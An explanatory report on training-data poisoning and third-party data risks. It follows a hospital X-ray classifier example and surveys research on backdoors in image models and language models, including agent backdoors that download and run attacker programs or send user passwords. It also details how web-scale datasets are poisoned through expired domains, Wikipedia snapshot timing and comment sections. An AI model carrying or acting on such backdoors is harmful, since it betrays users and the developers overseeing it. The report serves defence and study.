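# Training data integrity and validation as a defence against attack, and the risks of third-party datasets and libraries

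## How training data and outside software shape a model

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a diagnosis. An organisation that builds a model usually gets most of its examples and software from other people. Their mistakes, or an attacker's tampering, can affect the model.

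A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. To train one, developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input x with a label y, the correct answer. The training program measures how far the model's answer f(x) lies from the label, a penalty known as the loss L, and adds up the penalties over all n examples:

total loss = L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)

It then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the total smaller. Each example contributes one term to the total, with no record of who supplied it, so a planted example changes the parameters in the same way as a legitimate one.

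Official bodies recommend protecting training data for this reason. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) argues that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic. It is written for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published a companion document on the AI supply chain on 16 October 2025 with seven partner agencies from Asia, Europe, North America and New Zealand, and updated it on 5 March 2026. This document is for organisations and staff that develop or deploy AI systems, mainly in government and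 large enterprises.

### A hospital's X-ray classifier

A hospital might want a classifier that flags pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, but have only 6,000 suitable images, too few to train a good model from scratch. It could instead download a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large set of images, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

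*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project of this kind. A team based largely at hospitals and universities in Wuhan fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a general image-and-text model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a public X-ray collection and then on data from 27 hospitals, and tested it with working radiologists. They report that 6,000 images are enough to adapt the model to a new population. Starting from a specialised outside model also tends to give better results. In *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026), a fine-tuned chest X-ray model with 22 million parameters beat a combination of five networks first trained on everyday photographs, with about one-eighth of the computing delay. The hospital therefore has a sound medical reason to rely on outsiders.

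Third-party datasets, meaning data that someone else collected, labelled or generated, enter at the collection stage. The hospital adds one to its own 6,000 images. Public datasets are much larger than the hospital's archive. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) gives 377,000 images for MIMIC-CXR and 112,000 for ChestX-ray14, a set from the US National Institutes of Health. The hospital's staff did not take these images and cannot call the patients back.

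Each image then needs a label for whether it shows a collapsed lung. The hospital pays an annotation firm to label its own archive, while the public images come already labelled. Those labels may come from software rather than from a person who looked at the image. CheXpert, another public set, has 224,316 chest radiographs, and software extracted their labels from written radiology reports (Muthu and Shalen, *VIDS*, 2026).

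Curation turns the raw collection into a training set. Staff extract the images, filter out unusable ones, remove duplicates and mix the sources, a process called the curation pipeline. They do most of this with code, much of it from outside. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* read its images with pydicom, a free Python library for medical image files, discarded side views and corrupted files, and resized the rest to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Here pydicom is a dependency, meaning outside software that a program needs in order to run. The term also covers the software that pydicom itself needs, so the hospital depends on programmers its staff don't know.

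At the training stage, the hospital loads the training libraries and a pretrained model, which has already been shaped by other people's data. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) acknowledges the groups behind fifteen public datasets, and a hospital that fine-tuned such a model would inherit the influence of those datasets without downloading any of them. Even a modest project can have many suppliers. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) combined one hospital's private images with public images from two American sources, annotations from Deepwise AI Lab, and trained parameters from Microsoft, Google and Meta.

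After deployment, outsiders supply the model's inputs, such as scans from other clinics or a disc that a patient brings. The model's behaviour also affects care at this stage. In Bai and colleagues' trial, two junior radiologists read each patient's scan separately, one of them with a draft report from the model. The rate of pneumonia diagnoses was 55.2% with the draft and 36.4% without it. Bai and colleagues think the draft made the radiologists more confident. The model's output changed what doctors wrote, and a corrupted model's output could presumably do so too, although in this trial a senior radiologist checked every report before release.

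### Data poisoning in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities are easy to match to the hospital's suppliers.

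| Position in the hospital example | Capability in the taxonomy | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a public dataset, or anyone able to add images to it | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| Annotation firm | Control over labels | Data poisoning with wrong labels |
| Maintainer of a library | Source code control | Backdoors and other tampering through the training code |
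| Publisher of the pretrained model | Model control | Model poisoning: direct changes to the parameters |
| Sender of an image after deployment | Testing data control | Evasion attacks, and setting off an existing backdoor |

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may have one of three goals.

The crudest form of poisoning is general degradation, which the taxonomy lists as availability poisoning because it makes the model useless to everyone. In an early example, researchers trained spam filters on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to reject legitimate mail. Attaching wrong labels can have a similar effect, though the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the dataset. A hospital would probably notice because it sets aside some labelled images for testing. Vassilev and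 colleagues observe that this kind of poisoning tends to show up in the usual accuracy measures, which fall sharply.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs. The hospital's classifier might miss a collapsed lung in one particular patient or, in a variant aimed at a subgroup, in patients over eighty. If the chosen inputs are rare, average accuracy hardly changes, and a test set that contains none of them won't reveal the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defences against the subgroup variant.

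A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. BadNets (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In the hospital, the trigger could be a faint mark in the corner of an X-ray that makes the classifier answer "no pneumothorax". The poisoned terms in the loss involve only marked images, so training can lower them without reducing accuracy on other images.

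The hospital therefore learns little about backdoors from a test on clean images. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) stress this difficulty for medical models in particular in *BAPLe++*. They cite earlier experiments in which the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on several medical models while accuracy on clean images stayed high. The attacker in those experiments adapted the model and tuned the trigger along with it, which takes more control than someone who only contributes images has. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because someone must later get the trigger onto a real input.

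A radiologist looking for wrong labels would not find clean-label poisoning. The attacker controls the examples but not their labels, so every example looks correctly labelled. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis service and antivirus tools then label it. The hospital's equivalent is a public collection that accepts images from many contributors and has its own experts label them. An attacker submits X-rays of healthy lungs with slight changes to the pixels, and the experts correctly mark them "healthy". In one known method, the attacker chooses the changes so that the model's internal description of the image resembles that of a particular diseased X-ray. As the model learns to call the altered image healthy, it learns to call the diseased one healthy too. Clean-label attacks exist for all three aims. For backdoors,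 they typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but the attacker needs less access.

The hospital can also expose the classifier to attack again after deployment, by retraining it on images that arrive during use. Anyone who sends an image then supplies training data. The three real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them: Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016.

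Poisoning can weaken privacy as well as cause wrong answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites studies in which poisoned training data made it easier to work out whether a given record had been in the training set. For a hospital, that would be a breach of patient privacy.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to fool a model that is already trained. For example, an attacker can alter a few pixels of an X-ray, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and make a classifier miss a collapsed lung even if its training data had no flaws. The alteration exploits the way the model separates images into classes, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

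Data validation, the checking of training data for wrong or malicious content, addresses poisoning but does little against evasion. The hospital could inspect every training image by hand and the altered X-ray would still fool the model, because the training images were never tampered with. Real attackers use evasion, often without much mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, which had set aside 4,600 pages as uncertain. These included 100 evasion attempts, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

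The defences that have held up best against evasion change how the model learns or how it answers. In adversarial training, developers craft deceptive inputs and add them to the training set with the correct labels. Randomised smoothing uses the answer the model gives most often across many noisy copies of an input. Developers can also use formal verification to try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. The first two methods usually reduce accuracy, and verification is hard to scale to large networks. Adversarial training works by adding examples to the dataset, so a hospital that only screens its data gets none of the benefit.

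A backdoor can look like evasion when the attack happens, because both involve a doctored input. Removing the poisoned examples before training prevents the backdoor but does not stop evasion, which does not depend on poisoned examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre separates the two, listing poisoning as a risk to data and evasion as a risk to models. NSA, however, puts poisoned data and deceptive inputs under one heading with one list of countermeasures, most of which concern training data, so a reader could wrongly conclude that clean data protects against both.

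### Integrity, validation and provenance

Even when the only concern is poisoning, "checking the data" can mean several things. Data integrity is how far people can trust data because they know its origin and nobody has changed it without authorisation. Data validation is checking that the content is correct, expected and free of malicious material, whether or not anyone has changed it. Provenance is the record of where data or software came from and what people have done to it since. The terms overlap, and the definition of integrity that the NSA borrows from the US intelligence community also includes provenance. NIST uses "integrity violation" differently, for any attack that makes a model give wrong answers. Three cases from the hospital show why these distinctions matter.

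Suppose a known research group publishes a set of X-rays in which one of its members has planted a backdoor. A hospital downloads the set and confirms that every file matches the published original. The files pass every integrity check because their origin is known and nobody has changed them since release, but they are still malicious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that hashes and digital signatures, the usual tools for such checks, compare data with its source and miss anything that happened before publication. Only validating the content could catch the backdoor, and clean-label poisoning makes even that unlikely to work.

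Suppose a website that redistributes ChestX-ray14 has resized all the images to save space without telling anyone. Every file now differs from the original and fails an integrity check. Researchers routinely resize X-rays, and validation would find nothing wrong because the lungs look the same and the labels are still right. The hospital would still be right to ask questions, since the integrity check cannot distinguish a harmless change from a hostile one.

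The remaining case is a correct file of unknown origin. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung may be correctly labelled but have no record of who assigned the label or how. It passes validation, but the hospital cannot establish its integrity. Much medical data is like this. Using their own standard, Muthu and Shalen scored four widely used imaging datasets on five items of provenance, such as who made each annotation, with what tool and on what date. The average was 0.4 out of 5, and CheXpert scored zero, although its publisher is known. The scores reflect missing records for individual labels and give no reason to think the labels are wrong.

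Missing records become a problem when a source turns out to be bad, because the hospital then has to find everything that came from it. Copying between datasets makes this search harder. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of three-dimensional medical scans, used fingerprints computed from the appearance of images and found widespread reuse of the same material across public datasets. If chest X-ray collections share images in the same way, a hospital could delete a poisoned dataset and still train on its images because they had also arrived in another dataset under a different name.

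## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

An attacker who adds material to a public dataset usually controls only a small part of it. If the amount of poisoned data an attack needs grows with the dataset, large datasets are safer than small ones. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

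### A fixed share or a fixed number

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are just enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a corpus (a collection of text) of 10 million documents, or 0.0025% of the total. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, a larger corpus would require proportionally more poisoned documents, but if it needs a fixed number, 250 would be enough for a larger corpus too.

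| Documents in the corpus | 250 documents as a share | Poison needed if the share is fixed | Poison needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 250 | 250 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% (1 in 4 million) | 25,000 | 250 |

If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, a developer who collects 100 times as much data forces the attacker to plant 100 times as much poisoned data. The extra data gives no protection if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. It may even help the attacker, since a larger corpus draws on more places where someone could plant a document.

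### Early results, measured in percentages

Researchers used to describe an attack's strength by the share of data it needed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then gave the models ordinary post-training on clean data to see whether the effects of the poisoning would last.

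Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be confidential), or comply with a harmful request, depending on the attack, whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product over another or to believe a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas. All but the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, so they repeated it with less poisoned data. It still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

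These experiments can't show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned tokens matters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the two always changed together, with 0.001% equal to about a million poisoned tokens.

Daniel Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested the same share in a simulated attack published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents, reports that they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used collection of text, with medical misinformation. The resulting model was significantly more likely to produce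 harmful medical content.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks the model's answers rather than its training data. It compares the answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the proportion of harmful content caught with the proportion of alarms that are correct. If the 91.9% is the first of these proportions, the second is about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The check can catch misinformation from any source, including honest mistakes on the web. But it only works on claims that the graph covers, so it would be no use against a backdoor that does something other than make medical claims.

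### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters by changing the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison constant. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's dataset had 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and the smallest dataset had about 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times,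 which made 72 models.

The backdoor was again designed to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text is noticeably worse.

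The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. The backdoor also tended to appear at a similar stage of training in each model, after the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

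Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, to check that the result held for backdoors that do something other than produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

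One plausible explanation is that training on clean documents without the trigger does not undo what the model has learned about the trigger, so adding more of them need not weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments involving poison to learn the backdoor. In support of this, they found that the attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment.

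### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital does when it adapts someone else's model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

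"Near-constant" in the paper's title allows for a slight dependence on the size of the dataset. For the Llama runs, Souly and colleagues fitted this formula, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so it is unsafe to extend this one to much larger datasets.

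Training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular attack and training setup, so developers can't treat it as a safe limit for poisoned data.

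### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Producing gibberish is a narrow and mostly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex backdoors need more data, and they suggest future work on cases including AI agents, which take actions such as running commands. They also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In small trials, they fine-tuned the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor became much weaker or almost disappeared. That training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not target it so exactly.

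A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when it saw the trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them into agents that operate a computer's command line. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the malicious command.

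When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, even after all the clean post-training. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it succeeded on only 10.5%. The style of the poisoned documents mattered just as much. Writing them differently reduced the success rate from 92.7% to 3.2% with the same share of poisoned data.

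Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger. In the single training run they used for comparison, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Even the lowest share was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for reliable gibberish. This suggests that 250 documents would achieve little with this backdoor and trigger. However, the behaviour was more complex than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training, when some of the effect may have worn off. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also kept the corpus at one size, so their results don't show whether a larger corpus would need more poison.

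The evidence for a fixed number is stronger in fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send the user's passwords to an attacker once the computer's date reached a chosen year. They ran the training 161 times with a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half the dataset was poisoned. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the dataset showed no steady relation to success, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture, differing only in their random starting point, had success rates from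 23% to 99.7%.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to poison, with success on the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across the three sizes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one brand over another and found that larger models kept less of it after post-training. None of these studies pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters, far below the size of leading commercial systems, so applying the fixed-number result to those systems is an extrapolation, though it may well hold.

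### Whether adding clean data helps

Adding clean data until it greatly outnumbers anything an attacker could have contributed is not a reliable defence against backdoors. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats the 250-document result as evidence against relying on this approach. If 250 poisoned documents are enough in 10 million, adding 990 million clean ones leaves all 250 in place.

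Training on more clean examples than poisoned ones can also make a backdoor harder to notice. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, the clean examples taught the agent when to behave normally. Of 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 models did as well, and the backdoors in the other 20 were more likely to be noticed in ordinary use.

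Clean data can sometimes create a backdoor that the poison alone could not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but they carried statistical traces of the model that wrote them. The researchers attached the user name "Michael" to 5,000 of these lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, but this copy never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction and attached to other user names or none. The model trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

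Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model can link German to either. It tends to choose the task, which never comes up in normal conversation. Clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. They put this into a formula for L, the fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

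L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. At the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples, L stays near 0.03 however much clean data there is, so this attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

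The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues took a small classifier of handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The patch then made the classifier read those digits as 7 almost every time, with or without extra clean data. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch, the backdoor spread to unpoisoned digits, and its success on those rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding correctly labelled X-rays to a poisoned collection will weaken a backdoor, or that an outside dataset is safe because a model trained on it alone behaves well. Clarke and colleagues' language experiments used two small models and fine-tuning only, so it remains unknown whether clean data can strengthen poison in pretraining.

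More clean data does help against some kinds of poison, most clearly the kind that degrades a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text rises roughly as C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage. It might also help against false beliefs that don't depend on a trigger, because accurate medical text directly contradicts misinformation, whereas clean text doesn't contradict what a model has learned about a secret trigger. Alber and colleagues' result does not settle this, since a poisoned share of 0.001% did harm even though the dataset presumably contained plenty of accurate medical text.

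Some backdoors also seem to depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoning preference data, the human ratings that developers use in post-training. In that work, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with all harmful requests failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, the backdoor weakened once the poisoned data was so diluted that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

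The order of training also matters. Clean data that comes after the poison can weaken a backdoor, even when the same data mixed in with the poison would not. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success fell almost to zero. In pretraining the decline was slower, and its speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, so developers can't rely on later clean data to remove a backdoor either.

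Trusted data protects better against backdoors when it replaces untrusted data than when it is added to it. Replacing half of a web corpus with vetted documents removes about half of any poisoned documents spread evenly through the corpus, which could leave fewer than the attack needs. Adding vetted documents without removing any web documents leaves all the poisoned ones in place, even if the corpus doubles in size.

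All these experiments also began with the poison already in the training set. A real attacker needs web crawlers to collect the poisoned pages, which must then pass filters that discard most of what is collected. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone who posts poison in public comment sections might have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages for 250 poisoned documents to reach the final corpus. The fixed number applies only to documents that pass the filters, so filtering can still make an attack harder. If a filter removes 99% of the poison, 25,000 poisoned documents must reach it for 250 to get through.

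## How third-party datasets are tampered with before training

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in a training set has to put them where a developer will collect them. Outside data reaches developers by a few routes, and the risk of each depends on who controls the content, how late they can change it, and whether anyone could notice the change.

| Form of the data | Who controls the content | When it can change | Who could notice |
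|---|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | Whoever owns each website on the day of the download | Any time after the curator makes the list | A downloader who has fingerprints of the original files |
| Snapshot of a site that anyone can edit | Any editor | Until the site copies the page | Other editors, though often too late |
| Ordinary web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment | Until a crawler visits | The site's moderators, or the developer's filters |
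| Labels from contractors or volunteers | The person who does the labelling | Until delivery | Someone who labels the same examples again |
| Text or labels from another model | Whoever trained that model or wrote what it read | Whenever the model or its inputs change | A developer who can trace the output to its sources |

### Lists of web addresses

Image datasets with hundreds of millions of pictures are too big to pass around as files, and copyright or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. Their maintainers instead publish a list in which each entry gives a caption and the web address of an image, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-5B, one of the largest, has five billion entries. Someone who downloads an image two years later may get a different version from the one the maintainer saw.

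Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this weakness split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Website owners rent their domain names and sometimes let them lapse. Anyone can then buy the name and, without hacking anything, send a different picture to everyone who later requests the original.

In August 2022 the team calculated how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older lists had more lapsed domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have taken over 0.1% of it for $1,000.

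A targeted attack needs far fewer than 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on it. A domain's new owner can't edit the captions, so the researchers chose captions that already contained a particular word, such as "apple", and replaced the image for each with the same unrelated picture. The trained model gave the picture the chosen wrong label in six cases out of ten. In another test, they tried to make a filter for sexual images reject harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine pictures out of ten.

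People still download these lists. The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was a speculator serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed since release, but the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. The search covered two datasets and ended in August 2022, so it is weak evidence about the years since.

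The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes of their images, and the most popular download program can now check them. The check is optional, and some users will leave it off because it also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no image hashes. When reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. In May 2025 the NSA still called split-view poisoning a viable threat for anyone who uses web-scale data. It told curators to publish hashes and to download their own lists again periodically.

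### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live pages and instead publishes complete snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Developers who train on Wikipedia therefore mostly use the snapshots. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

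A malicious edit would almost always fail unless it was well timed. Wikipedia's copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia published its progress, so the researchers could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edit history, they also found that about a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From these two facts they calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

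NSA quotes the 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. Reaching that share would mean editing every article around a single snapshot without getting blocked, and Carlini and colleagues themselves expect bans and edit limits to prevent this. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot, about 1 in 15. At that rate, an attacker would need some 3,800 such edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, and that much vandalism would probably attract attention. Poisoning a few particular articles is much easier, and the attacker can keep trying.

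Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or delay the release of each snapshot while editors review it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem before they published. Two years later, the NSA still recommended both measures and described the snapshot times as known.

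The bigger change is that developers now rely less on Wikipedia for training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Frontrunning remains a greater worry for datasets in languages other than English, which tend to contain a larger share of Wikipedia text.

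### Comments on ordinary web pages

About 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page, so an attacker who later buys a page's lapsed domain can't change that copy. Attackers also can't be sure which pages Common Crawl will visit, but they can post in the comment sections of a great many pages that belong to other people.

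Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted in this way would end up in a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They also took stored copies of pages and replaced the real comments with poisoned ones, question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. A standard program that extracts a page's main text and removes menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

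The third probability came from running the pages through the Dolma 3 filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality test, which leaves 5.5%. Altogether:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. But most of those pages have no comment section, which an attacker can see before trying. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 would accept a comment, so an attacker who tried only such pages would need only that many. Choosing only English pages would reduce the number further, since the English test removed more than half of the pages that reached it.

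The target of 250 may be too low for comments, though. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37-word comment has roughly 50. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text, and neither team tested whether so little could plant a backdoor.

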